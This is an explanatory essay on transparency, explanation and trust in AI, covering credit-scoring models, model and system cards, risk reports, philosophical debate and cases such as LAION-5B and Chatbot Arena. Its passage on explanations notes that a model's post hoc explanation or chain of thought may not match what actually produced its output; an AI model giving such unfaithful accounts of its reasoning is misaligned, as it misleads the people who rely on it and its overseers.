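# Transparency and explanation as conditions of trust in AI, and developers' commitments to publish safety research

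## Meanings of transparency, explanation and trust

Transparency in artificial intelligence (AI) is the availability of information about an AI system or its developer to people outside the team that built it. It covers both explanations and disclosures, though one is often provided without the other. An explanation is an account of why a system gave a particular output. A disclosure is a developer's release of specific information, such as a system's training data sources, test results or known limitations. Governments, companies and researchers often treat both as conditions of trust. On this view, people can trust a system's decisions only if its developers disclose how they built it and the system can produce explanations for those decisions. Philosophers, economists, computer scientists, psychologists and lawyers have written about this claim, but they do not always use its main terms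 in the same sense.

A woman asks her bank for a $15,000 loan and is refused because a credit-scoring model, which estimates from applicants' records how likely they are to repay, scores her just below the bank's cut-off. She wants to know which facts counted against her, whether any of them are wrong, and what she could change before she applies again. In some places the law entitles her to reasons. The bank, which bought the model from a software company, needs to know how often the scores are wrong and whether the company tested the model on people like its own customers. A regulator is more concerned with the pattern across many thousands of applicants than with her case, for instance whether the model turns down one ethnic group more often than another with the same repayment record. An outside researcher who doubts the software company's accuracy figure needs the test data, or at least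 a description of the test exact enough to repeat it.

The reasons that would satisfy the applicant are of little use to the regulator, because each refusal can have a plausible reason even when the model treats a whole group unfairly. The researcher's test data would not help the applicant.

### Why a trained model is opaque

Some scoring models are easy to follow. A simple one multiplies each fact about the applicant by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

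z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The x's are facts such as income, debts and missed payments, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant. A standard formula, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), then turns the total, z, into a probability of repayment. With ten facts, a clerk with a calculator can see which term lowered the applicant's total. This is an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow its calculation directly. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) gives another example, a small decision tree, which is a branching series of questions about the input.

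A neural network chains many such sums together. Each unit in its first layer takes its own weighted sum of the inputs and applies a nonlinear step, such as setting negative values to zero. The next layer takes weighted sums of those results, and so on until the last layer produces a score. The weights come from training, which usually starts with random values, runs the network over records of past loans, compares its scores with who repaid, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many rounds, the developer has a large table of numbers, the model's parameters, that predicts well. But the effect of income on the score now depends on all the other inputs, and there may be no single number in the table that stands for "income" or "missed payment". A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, typically has billions of parameters.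 Its developers can inspect every one and still be unable to say why it gave one answer rather than another.

This is only one way in which a system can be hard to understand. The sociologist Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), distinguished three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy, lack of expertise in the reader, and the complexity of machine learning itself, whose mathematics does not match the way people reason. The remedies differ. If the software company keeps its ten-term formula secret, the formula is opaque to the applicant however simple it is, and publishing it would solve that problem. An applicant who cannot read the published formula would also need someone, such as a consumer adviser, to explain it to her. If the model is a large neural network, even the adviser could not understand it from its published weights.

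A system is opaque when secrecy, complexity or both prevent people from tracing its outputs to reasons they understand. Companies sometimes blame complexity when the obstacle is secrecy. The distinction matters because a law or a change of policy can quickly remove secrecy but can do very little about complexity.

### Explaining a decision, explaining a model, disclosing facts

Telling an applicant "Your debts are 48% of your income, and at 35% you would have passed" explains one decision. An explanation of the whole model would describe how it treats applicants in general, for example that missed payments in the past year weigh more than older ones, or that income above a certain level stops making a difference. Disclosure concerns the developer's work, such as which bank's records it used, how it tested the model and what it found. A developer can disclose a great deal about a model that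 nobody can explain, or give a reason for every decision while disclosing nothing about where the data came from.

When a neural network scores an application, the reason the applicant receives is usually a post hoc explanation. A separate method or the model itself produces it afterwards, and it is not read directly from the model's workings. One common method changes the applicant's details a little at a time, measures how the score changes, and reports the details that changed it most. Such an explanation needs faithfulness, the degree to which it matches what produced the output. Suppose the network relied heavily on the applicant's postcode but the explanation cites her debts. She could find the reason believable, spend a year paying down her debts, apply again and get the same answer.

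Language models raise the same difficulty in another form. Many of them write a chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. This text is itself an output of the model. Even if it reads like a record of the calculation, its fluency is not evidence that the written steps led to the answer.

### Trust, reliance and warranted trust

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output, whatever one thinks of it. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), a review of the field, gives the example of a physician who relies on a medical system by delegating predictions to it and accepting them. A loan officer whose employer requires her to follow a system's score relies on it even if she thinks it is worthless, and a colleague may trust the score but still check it. Overreliance is following a system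 when it is wrong.

Jacovi, Miller and colleagues define trust as requiring risk, because someone with nothing to lose has no need to trust. The loan officer risks a default. The applicant risks being refused a loan she deserves, or being charged a higher interest rate on it, though the question of trust arises for her only if she has some choice about using the system. Trust also requires what Jacovi and colleagues call a contract, which is something particular that the person expects of the model. A person trusts a model with respect to a contract if she believes the model can fulfil it and accepts being vulnerable to what the model does. The bank's contract might be that scores predict defaults, while the applicant's might be that the model will not lower her score because of where she was born. The same model can fulfil the bank's contract and violate hers, so whether it deserves trust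 depends on which contract is meant.

On this account, a model is trustworthy if it is capable of keeping to the contract, whatever anyone thinks of it. Trust is warranted when the trustworthiness of the system or developer justifies it. Jacovi and colleagues propose a causal test, in which a person's trust is warranted if making the model worse would lower it, and unwarranted otherwise. For example, a user might trust a model because its interface is well designed. Companies that can afford good interfaces may also be able to afford good models, so her trust may never let her down, but it is still unwarranted because it does not depend on the quality of the predictions. To test for warranted trust, Jacovi and colleagues suggest measuring people's trust, then handicapping the model or replacing it with one that is always right, and measuring trust again.

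Trust in a model can be warranted in two ways, and only one requires understanding the model. Jacovi and colleagues compare a doctor who cites respectable studies for a diagnosis with a doctor who has a long history of correct diagnoses. To trust a model as one trusts the first doctor, the user must understand its actual reasoning and find that it agrees with her own idea of good reasoning. A simple model does not guarantee this, because a layperson can follow every branch of a small decision tree for a specialist task without knowing whether the branches are sensible. Trusting a model for its track record requires no explanation of its reasoning, but it does require trusting whoever tested it. The bank cannot judge the software company's tests unless the company discloses whom it tested the model on and how, so this kind of trust depends on transparency from the developer rather than transparency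 of the model.

The same terms also apply to the developer itself. A company that promises to publish its safety tests has offered the public something like a contract, and trust in the company is warranted if it depends on whether the company can and does keep the promise.

### The documents developers publish

Much of this disclosure reaches the public in a few standard kinds of document. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, borrowed one from the electronics industry, where a datasheet with operating characteristics and test results accompanies every component. Their datasheet is a set of questions for the people who create a dataset, about:

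- why they made it and who paid
- what it contains
- how they collected it, and whether the people in it knew and consented
- how they cleaned and labelled it
- what others should and should not use it for
- how they will distribute and maintain it

The wording of a datasheet's questions discourages yes-or-no answers. One question is whether the data is a sample of a larger set and, if so, whether the sample is representative. This matters for credit data because a bank's repayment records cover only the people it has lent to. A datasheet is the creator's own account of a dataset, and Gebru and colleagues do not intend it as proof of what the dataset contains.

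A model card documents a trained model, much as a datasheet documents a dataset. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed a record of one or two pages in nine sections: model details, intended use, relevant factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. The most important content is test results for separate groups of people and for combinations of groups, since a credit model might perform well for women and for pensioners but badly for women who are pensioners. The intended readers range from engineers and policymakers to the people a model affects, who might use a card to pursue a remedy. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that companies should not have to reveal proprietary training techniques in a card, and they accepted that details of the training data might be impossible to provide.

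Models seldom work alone, however. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) introduced a card for the whole system that ranks posts in an Instagram feed. Meta pointed out that the same image classifier may flag harmful content in one product and recommend posts in another, so a card for the classifier alone describes neither product. It also warned that too much detail could help people attack or reverse-engineer a system. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), a later proposal for such cards, locates risk in the whole path from data through model to product. In the loan example, a system card would cover the bank's cut-off and the officer's power to overrule the score, neither of which is part of the model.

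Developers of large language models now use both "model card" and "system card" for the document they publish with a new model or product to report its intended use, test results, safeguards and limitations. These documents are now longer than the original two pages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one language model, has more than two hundred pages. It covers topics including help with biological weapons, computer hacking, honesty and coding performance. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. The card describes the training data in less than a page, giving kinds of source (public web pages, public and private datasets, text generated by other models) but no list of individual sources. Emphasis varies by company. Among the documents that *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) compares, Google's for Gemini 3 has detailed sections on training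 data and architecture, xAI's for Grok 4.1 concentrates on refusals and resistance to attack, and OpenAI's for GPT-5 gives the most space to safety tests.

A risk report is a periodic document in which a developer assesses the severe risks of its models and defends its decisions about them. It covers the developer's models together, unlike a system card, which accompanies one release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, calls for a report every three to six months. Each report must set out the threats considered, the evidence about what the models can do, the safeguards and how well they work, the risk that remains, and whether the benefits justify it. It must also disclose noteworthy departures from the practices in the previous report. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, described these reports as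 valuable for transparency but added in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

Redaction is the removal of material from the public version of a document. Anthropic allows it for reasons that include legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy, with a notice wherever something is missing. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* states that some passages were removed because they would directly increase the risk of misuse, and others because they were commercially sensitive to a degree the public benefit did not justify. An entire appendix can be removed, as in the first report Anthropic issued under the current version of its policy, where an entry on the contents page reads only "Appendix redacted".

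Safety research papers, a different kind of disclosure, report a method for finding or reducing harmful behaviour, ideally in enough detail for other laboratories to repeat the work. They can be useful even to people who never use the developer's products. A developer charter is a public statement of the aims and principles by which a company asks others to judge it; the OpenAI Charter is the best-known example. A company may promise in its charter to publish research, but that promise does not replace the published research.

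### What would count as evidence

The claim that trust requires transparency can mean that people will not trust a system they know nothing about, which is a psychological claim. It can also mean that they should not trust it, because without information their trust is unwarranted even when it happens to be well placed. Researchers can study the psychological claim with experiments and surveys. An experiment can add an explanation and record whether people stop following the system when it is wrong, whereas a survey mostly records what people say about their attitudes. Neither method can establish that a system deserves trust. Philosophical and economic arguments address the claim about justification, for example by examining whether a long record of success could be enough to warrant trust in a system that nobody understands. Tests of explanation methods matter to both claims, since an unfaithful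 explanation may raise trust without warranting it.

Documented cases can show that a disclosure let an outsider catch an error, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens, because errors that stay hidden are not documented. Statutes and charters set out what developers must reveal or have promised to reveal, and the enforcement record shows whether anybody holds them to it. Audits of disclosure count what developers have revealed, but counting disclosures does not verify them. Evidence of what a laboratory has withheld is the hardest to get, since outsiders depend on redaction notices, former employees, and the few reviewers whom the laboratory allows to read the full text.

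## Arguments about whether trust requires transparency

People who say that trust in AI requires transparency rarely set out their reasons step by step. A fair reconstruction has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People should trust an AI system or its developer only as far as it is trustworthy.
2. To do so, they need evidence of how trustworthy it is.
3. A record of good results is not enough evidence, so people must also understand why the system gives the outputs it does.
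4. Outsiders can judge the record only if the developer discloses how it built and tested the system, and they can understand the outputs only if the system explains them.
5. Therefore people can trust an AI system as they should only if its developer discloses and the system explains.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. Most of the disagreement is about premises 3 and 4. Without premise 3, the argument supports disclosure alone. The conclusion also covers only what trust requires, which does not mean that people will or should trust a developer who discloses, since a developer might disclose that its system is dangerous.

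### Trust and evidence

Premise 1 has exceptions among people. Parents sometimes trust a teenager with the house keys before she has earned it, in the hope that the trust will make her more responsible. A credit model does not become more accurate because a loan officer trusts it, so this reason for trusting early does not apply to it. Jacovi and colleagues argue that trust that exceeds trustworthiness leads to misuse, and trust that falls short of it leads to disuse. For example, a bank that ignores a good model may go back to worse guesses. Unwarranted trust sells a product as well as warranted trust does, and Jacovi and colleagues concede that some organisations may not care whether their users' trust is warranted unless regulation makes them care.

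Premise 2 does not specify who must hold the evidence. Few people who take a medicine have read the trials. Jacovi and colleagues argue that an expert's opinion can give a non-expert warranted trust in a model, though the non-expert must then decide whether the expert deserves trust. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, a selection from her Reith Lectures for the BBC, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) argued more generally that every guarantee needs someone to back it, so a chain of guarantees helps only if it ends with somebody people already trust. Evidence can reduce how much people must take on trust but cannot eliminate it.

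### Whether a track record is enough

The best-known counterexamples to premise 3 come from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they are still unsure how lithium steadies mood. Experience had shown that the drugs helped, which was reason enough to take them. Relying on theory has sometimes harmed patients. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from returning, until clinical trials disproved it. If an opaque model finds cancers that an interpretable one misses, a hospital that insists on the interpretable one will leave some patients undiagnosed.

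A model's reasons can also be hard to read correctly. One neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The rating looked absurd but was accurate, because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. It correctly forecast deaths under existing treatment, but using it to decide who needed treatment would have been dangerous. The researchers concluded that they should use a less accurate model in which they could see and correct the weight on asthma. A defender of opaque models would say instead that the hospital needed to know what the training data recorded, and to use the model only for the task on which it had been tested.

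Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, generalize the case for relying on results into a view they call computational reliabilism. On their view, a doctor is justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if nobody can follow the process. To judge a program that calculates chemotherapy doses, for example, the doctor would want to know whether its developers had compared its output with known solutions and experimental data, whether the results depended on some accident of the model's design, how the program had performed in earlier use, and what specialists thought of it. The answers can vary from place to place. Durán and Jongsma note that the reliability of Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, differed between a hospital in New York and one in Copenhagen.

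They also doubt that explanations can do what premise 3 requires. Suppose an opaque program classifies moles, and a second program produces a heat map of the parts of the image that affected the classification. The doctor needs a reason to trust the second program, and if it is opaque too, she has the same problem she had with the first.

This regress does not apply to interpretable models, which the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin recommends for all high-stakes decisions, because they need no second program to explain them. It is also a weaker objection to post hoc explanations than it seems. By the standard that Durán and Jongsma apply to the mole classifier, a doctor could believe the heat map without knowing how the second program worked, if tests showed that such maps were usually faithful.

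Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, accept that doctors used aspirin long before they understood how it worked, but point out that aspirin works the same way every year and a model may not. They imagine a program that grades the severity of cancers and has learned that patients from one postcode, near a toxic factory, tend to have serious ones. Five years later the factory has closed, and the program overstates the danger to patients from that postcode. Surgeons remove tumours that would never have caused trouble, and the operations look like successes because nobody can see what would have happened without them. Véliz and colleagues say that only randomised trials would reveal the error. They are calling for better evidence of results, though an explanation that cited the postcode might also have alerted a doctor who knew that the factory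 had closed.

Their other worry is that an opaque recommendation can contain a value judgement. A program that recommends a course of chemotherapy may in effect weigh a longer life against more pain, and the patient cannot tell how. Durán and Jongsma agree that reliability does not settle what to do. Two doctors may believe the same warning that a premature baby is likely to develop a dangerous infection. One gives antibiotics at once, while the other waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects, and both are putting the baby's safety first.

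Véliz and colleagues also noted an inconsistency in the original article, which says in one place that reliabilism does not require transparency and in another that transparency is necessary. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) replied that their list of signs of reliability could be extended and that nobody had to open up the algorithm. On this view, transparency is one useful sign of reliability among several.

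A model's overall accuracy can hide patterns in its errors that a user needs to know about. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that is right only half the time but whose errors follow a pattern. If a credit model were right about 90% of salaried applicants and 10% of an equal number of self-employed ones, its overall accuracy would be 50%, yet a loan officer who knew the pattern could make good use of the model. An explanation of the model might reveal the pattern. Separate test results for each group would also reveal it, and a developer can disclose those without explaining the model.

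Premise 3 is therefore too strong as a general rule. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of the medical debate, found a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical system that lacks explanations. But the case for disclosure gets stronger. According to Jacovi and colleagues, test results justify trust only if the test cases resemble those the model will meet, those cases do not change much over time, and the test measures what the user cares about. Fairness, for instance, has several mathematical definitions, and no model can satisfy them all, so an outsider who reads that a model passed a fairness test needs to know which definition the developer used.

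### Explanation as a matter of fairness

Explanation can also be defended without appealing to trust. In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced a model to rate its teachers and used the ratings to help decide whom to fire. The dismissed teachers could find nobody to explain why. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that institutions owe explanations to people in this position. On her test, a right must protect an important and widespread interest from a real threat, do so better than the alternatives, and impose only burdens that nobody could reasonably reject. The interest in this case is what she calls informed self-advocacy, which is people's ability to influence the rules they live under, plan their lives to meet those rules, and challenge mistakes. The need for it is greatest in institutions that people cannot avoid and in which others have power over them.

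Vredenburgh argues that evidence alone does not meet this need. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skilled jobs, and every employer turned him down. A friend told him he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm's father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint, but most applicants would not have known what to make of the score. They would have needed the employer to explain why it thought the test was relevant to the job.

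However, an explanation simple enough for most people to use may be inaccurate, a detailed one may be useless to anyone but an expert, and tailoring one to each person could cost institutions too much. Vredenburgh replies that people need free expert help and an explanation of the general rules and the reasons for them, rather than a trace of the calculation in their own case. She cites an Australian system that looked for welfare overpayments by spreading each claimant's yearly income evenly across the year, which made seasonal workers appear to have earned money in periods when they had earned none. After campaigners publicised the method, claimants could correct mistaken debts without learning how the system had handled their own files.

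Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that the public must be able to know about and challenge the power that governs it, and that opaque systems may make this impossible. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that, in most cases, people have no right to most kinds of explanation. One difficulty is that decision-makers cannot always state their criteria in advance. A bank can publish a debt limit, but an employer hiring for a new kind of job may have to discover what makes a good candidate, and any rule simple enough for outsiders to check might select worse candidates. Vredenburgh thinks the explanation required should depend on the stakes. She rejects opaque systems that impose serious harms or decide on entitlements if people have no chance to learn how to meet the rules, but accepts rougher explanations where an institution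 distributes benefits such as jobs.

If her argument succeeds, it supports requiring explanations even from a system with an excellent record, which premise 3 could not do. But it is narrower, because it applies only to serious decisions by institutions that people cannot escape and so have little choice about trusting. It would not require a music service to explain a recommendation.

### Whether people meet the same standard

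Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics of AI overrate the explanations people give. A loan officer may decide in the first few seconds, based on an applicant's clothes and manner, then give a respectable reason about income and even believe it. A judge's written reasons justify a ruling but do not describe the brain processes that produced it. Zerilli and colleagues favour a right to explanation, but they conclude that automated systems should give the same practical kind of reasons that people do, in terms of goals and beliefs, and that regulators should not usually demand an explanation of how the systems work internally.

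In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill attributes a stronger argument to them and rejects it. In Hill's version, opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, so it is a mistake to worry that it should be more transparent. That inference is doubtful, because if loan officers are as opaque as neural networks, banks might ask more of their loan officers. Courts and public bodies already check human judgement with committees, appeals and cross-examination, which would be less necessary if people's stated reasons were always reliable.

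There are also reasons to treat machines differently from people. When an automated car fails to brake, the explanation "it detected no obstacle" may be true, but the engineers repairing it need to know which component failed and why. A person has a claim to mental privacy that software lacks. One model may also decide millions of cases, so a single flaw can do far more damage than one officer's prejudice.

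The comparison does help to show how much explanation premise 4 should require. A loan applicant needs reasons she can act on, and a description of a network's layers would not provide them. But the comparison does not justify unfaithful explanations. A respectable reason that had nothing to do with the decision misleads her equally whether it comes from a person or a program.

### When disclosure does not help

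Premise 4, that the developer is the only source of evidence about a system's record, is too strong for systems in public use. Anyone with an account can test a chatbot, and Jacovi and colleagues regard cases from actual use as the most realistic evidence of how a model behaves. However, outsiders cannot test a model that its developer keeps for internal use, or see what data went into it.

A more common complaint is that disclosures may be poor evidence. O'Neill accepts that transparency destroys secrecy, but she thinks deception damages trust more than secrecy does, and transparency may do little to prevent deception. People who know the public will read their words may write something bland or evasive, and readers then face many claims that they cannot sort into true and false. A developer that expects critics to search its system card for admissions has the same incentive. O'Neill's remedy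 is to give people the means to check what others tell them, so her objection is strongest against disclosures that nobody can check. If a developer describes a test in enough detail for others to repeat it, lying about the result becomes risky.

*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) lists ten limits of transparency, several of which concern power. Exposure changes an organisation's behaviour only if the organisation is vulnerable to it, and if bad practices continue afterwards, the public may become more cynical. Data brokers, which trade in personal information, have so far withstood calls for openness. An organisation can also hide things through disclosure, for example by handing over hundreds of reams of printed records so that nobody finds the damaging page. Transparency often leaves individuals to find the information, understand it and act on it alone. A loan applicant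 might learn exactly how her bank's model works but have no other bank to go to.

These are good reasons to doubt that disclosure is sufficient, but the numbered argument is only that it is necessary. Ananny and Crawford want to use the limits of transparency to design better forms of accountability that would cover the people and institutions around a system as well as its code. *Transparent to whom?*, an article on algorithmic accountability, concludes that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience. That audience can be small, since a regulator or a newspaper can read what most users never will, as long as it has the skill to understand it and some power to act.

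### Voluntary disclosure

Even if trust requires disclosure, the law may not have to compel it. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed how self-interest could lead sellers to reveal what they know. Suppose each developer knows the quality of its own system on a scale from 0 to 100, while customers know only that every value is equally likely. A developer can disclose its quality or stay silent, but it cannot lie, because customers can check what it discloses. Its earnings equal the quality customers believe its system has, so if they believe the quality is 60, it earns 60.

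If every developer stayed silent, customers would rate each of them at the average, 50. Any developer above 50 would then gain by disclosing. Once those developers had disclosed, the silent ones would lie between 0 and 50 and average 25, so everyone above 25 would gain by disclosing, the average of the rest would fall to 12.5, and so on. In general, if customers rate silent developers at m, everyone above m discloses, and the silent ones range from 0 to m, with an average of m/2. The customers' belief is correct only if m = m/2, so m = 0. Customers therefore give silent developers the lowest possible rating, and practically every developer discloses.

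Now suppose that disclosure costs 20. Let t be the quality at which a developer earns the same either way. Developers below t stay silent and average t/2, so that is what silence earns. A developer at t that discloses earns t − 20. Therefore:

t − 20 = t/2, so t = 40

Only developers above 40 disclose, and customers put the silent ones at 20.

| Quality | Earnings if it discloses | Earnings if it stays silent | Better choice |
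|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10 | 20 | Silence |
| 35 | 15 | 20 | Silence |
| 40 | 20 | 20 | Either |
| 60 | 40 | 20 | Disclosure |
| 100 | 80 | 20 | Disclosure |

Silence is still a bad sign, but customers can no longer tell which silent developers have the worst systems, so they underrate the developer at 35 and overrate the one at 10. For any cost up to 50, the threshold is twice the cost, so 60% of developers would stay silent at a cost of 30, and all of them would at a cost of 50. Disclosure also leaves developers as a group worse off. With a cost of 20, they earn 38 on average, compared with 50 if nobody disclosed, because disclosure moves income from worse systems to better ones and 60% of developers pay for it. An industry might therefore prefer that nobody disclose, even though each good developer would gain by disclosing.

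### Why AI developers may stay silent

The model assumes that customers can check developers' claims. If they can't, a developer at 10 can claim to be at 90, so customers learn to ignore such claims and go back to rating every developer at 50. Outsiders can fairly easily check how a publicly available AI model performs on a published test, but they can seldom check statements about training data or about the safeguards on a model that only the company's staff use. A developer can also run twenty tests and report only the best five results, all of which would prove accurate if checked.

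Developers also don't always know their own quality. Suppose that half of them, chosen at random, have never run the relevant test, and that customers cannot tell which. Customers will then judge silence less harshly, because a silent developer may simply have no result to report. Even if disclosure is free, developers that have run the test and know their quality is below about 41 do better by staying silent.

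Customers also have to notice silence and treat it as a bad sign. Suppose half of them don't, and always value a silent developer at 50. With a disclosure cost of 20, the threshold for disclosing rises from 40 to 60. Silent developers are now worth 30 on average, so a silent developer earns 40, halfway between 30 and 50. A developer at 60 also keeps 40 after paying to disclose. This kind of inattention seems plausible with AI, because a customer who doesn't know what a system card should contain won't notice what is missing.

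Finally, disclosed information can help rivals and attackers. *Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data*, an article on transparency and accountability, discusses several drawbacks of full transparency, including the loss of a company's competitive edge, people gaming a published algorithm, and the loss of privacy when datasets become public. Some of these drawbacks may be greater for better developers, since the best methods are the most worth copying. Suppose copying by rivals took away 60% of the value of whatever quality a developer disclosed. Even a developer with a quality of 100 would keep only 40 by disclosing, but would earn 50 if everyone stayed silent. Nobody would disclose, so nobody could judge a developer's quality from its silence.

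Harm from attackers falls largely on the public, so a developer that considers only its own interests may disclose too much. Ananny and Crawford note that Leonardo da Vinci withheld the details of his submarine designs for fear that people would use them to kill. A legal duty to disclose would make developers reveal some of what they now withhold, but it would not by itself make their claims checkable, and it could increase the harm from attackers unless it exempted dangerous details.

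Evidence is needed to settle how much these arguments matter in practice. The value of explanations depends on how faithful they are and whether they help people catch a system's mistakes, and experiments have found that explanations can also raise trust in wrong answers. Voluntary disclosure depends on how much it costs and how customers react when developers don't disclose. Audits have recorded falling disclosure scores among AI developers, which could mean that customers care little or that the costs have risen. Developers are usually best placed to measure those costs, but they have an interest in overstating them.

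## Cases where disclosure let others check a claim

A developer's disclosures determine what outsiders can check. If a developer lists its training data, people can search it for illegal, private or pirated material. If it fully describes how it tested a model, they can repeat the test and judge whether the published score is typical. If it states the model's known limitations, buyers know which failures to look for.

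### Training data

LAION-5B is an index of about 5.8 billion images on the public web. LAION, a German nonprofit, built it for AI research and let anyone download it. Each entry gives an image's web address rather than the image itself, along with its caption and an estimate of how likely the image is to be sexual or otherwise "not safe for work". Early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion were trained on images from parts of the index.

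David Thiel, chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023) that the index linked to hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse. He was following up a tip from Alex Champandard, an AI researcher who had found a caption that seemed to describe child exploitation. Champandard had also noticed an earlier warning. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, someone flagged a similar entry in August 2022 on Hugging Face, the site that distributed the index, and an engineer who had worked on the index replied in March 2023.

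The law forbids people to go looking for such images, so Thiel's team had to check them without opening them. Thiel described the method in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. The team sent web addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. They began with the entries that LAION's software had rated most likely to be unsafe, and passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff could lawfully view them. They then used numerical summaries of the pictures' content to find entries that resembled the confirmed ones, and scanned those too.

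The team found 3,226 suspected images, and outside bodies confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*. About 30% of the links they checked were already dead, so developers who had downloaded the images earlier may have trained on more. LAION withdrew the index on 19 December 2023, the day before the report came out. LAION (2024) later compared the index with more than 16 million fingerprints from child-protection organisations and removed 2,236 links, including those to the 1,008 confirmed images. It regards 2,236 as an upper limit on the links that still led to such images, because many were probably dead. Human Rights Watch (2024) searched the same index for a different problem and found personal photographs of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children.

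Disclosure made these checks possible, but the index had been public for more than a year before Thiel began, and LAION's leaders had known since 2021 that it might include abuse images. The check also required someone with access to PhotoDNA and a lawful way to confirm the matches. Cleaning the index did not change the models that developers had already trained on it. Thiel called for those models to be withdrawn, but an older version of Stable Diffusion remained available until August 2024, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

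Thiel suspects that other image generators have the same problem to varying degrees, but most of their developers keep the training data secret. An open developer's faults are more likely to be discovered, so a count of documented cases could make LAION look worse than a company whose secret dataset contained far more illegal images.

Lawsuits sometimes reveal information that a company would never publish, because a court can order it to hand over its records. Anthropic's system cards describe training data by kind of source, which does not tell an author whether a particular book is included. In 2024 a group of authors sued the company in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, alleging that it had trained its models on books from Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, two collections of pirated copies, as Courthouse News reported. The litigation established that Anthropic had downloaded millions of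 pirated books. According to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026), Judge William Alsup held that companies may train on books they have bought, but that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from pirated ones.

In September 2025 Judge Alsup gave preliminary approval to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge's Approval* (2025) put the payment at about $3,000 for each of 482,460 books and reported that Anthropic must destroy the pirated files. Another judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026, and Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) noted several appeals.

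The authors had a legal claim valuable enough to justify a long case, and a judge who could compel the company to answer. Few people who doubt a developer have either. With a public index like LAION's, an author could have looked up her book without suing, though she might still have had to sue to be paid. The training-data summaries that the European Union and California's AB 2013 now require are much less detailed than that.

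### Methods

Readers cannot interpret a test score unless they know how the developer obtained it, including how many versions the developer tried and which results it left out. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website that ranks language models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into scores, adjusting for the strength of each model's opponents. Ignoring ties, a model that leads another by 17 points should win about 52% of the votes between them, and one that leads by 100 points should win about 64%.

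*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers had privately tested many variants of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 variants shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and Google tested at least 10 between January and March 2025.

To see why this misleads, suppose that a model's true score is 1200, but chance makes each test come out either 20 points too high or 20 points too low, with equal probability. A developer that tests one copy gets 1200 on average. If it tests two identical copies and publishes the higher score, it ends up with 1180 only when both tests come out low, which happens a quarter of the time. Its average is therefore ¾ × 1220 + ¼ × 1180 = 1210. With more copies, the advantage grows:

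| Identical copies tested | Chance that the best score is 1220 | Average published score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1200 |
| 2 | 75% | 1210 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 1215 |
| 5 | 96.9% | 1218.75 |

The model is no better in the last row than in the first. Suppose a rival with a true score of 1210 takes a single test, which gives it either 1190 or 1230. The weaker model will rank above it 25% of the time if its developer tests one copy, and 48% of the time if its developer tests five. Every published score is a genuine test result, so to judge a score, a reader would need to know how many copies the developer tested and, ideally, what they all scored.

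Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model on the real leaderboard under different names. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different variants of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

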